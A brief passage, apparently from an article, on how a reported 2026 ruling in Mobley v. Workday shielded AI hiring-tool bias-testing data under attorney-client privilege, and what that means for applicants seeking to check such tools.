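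Applicants may never see the results of such tests. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company usually can't rely on its tests in court and also claim privilege over them, so one that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them. A company with bad results can withhold them. Applicants would then have to run their own tests, and they would need the company's prompts, settings and model to do so.
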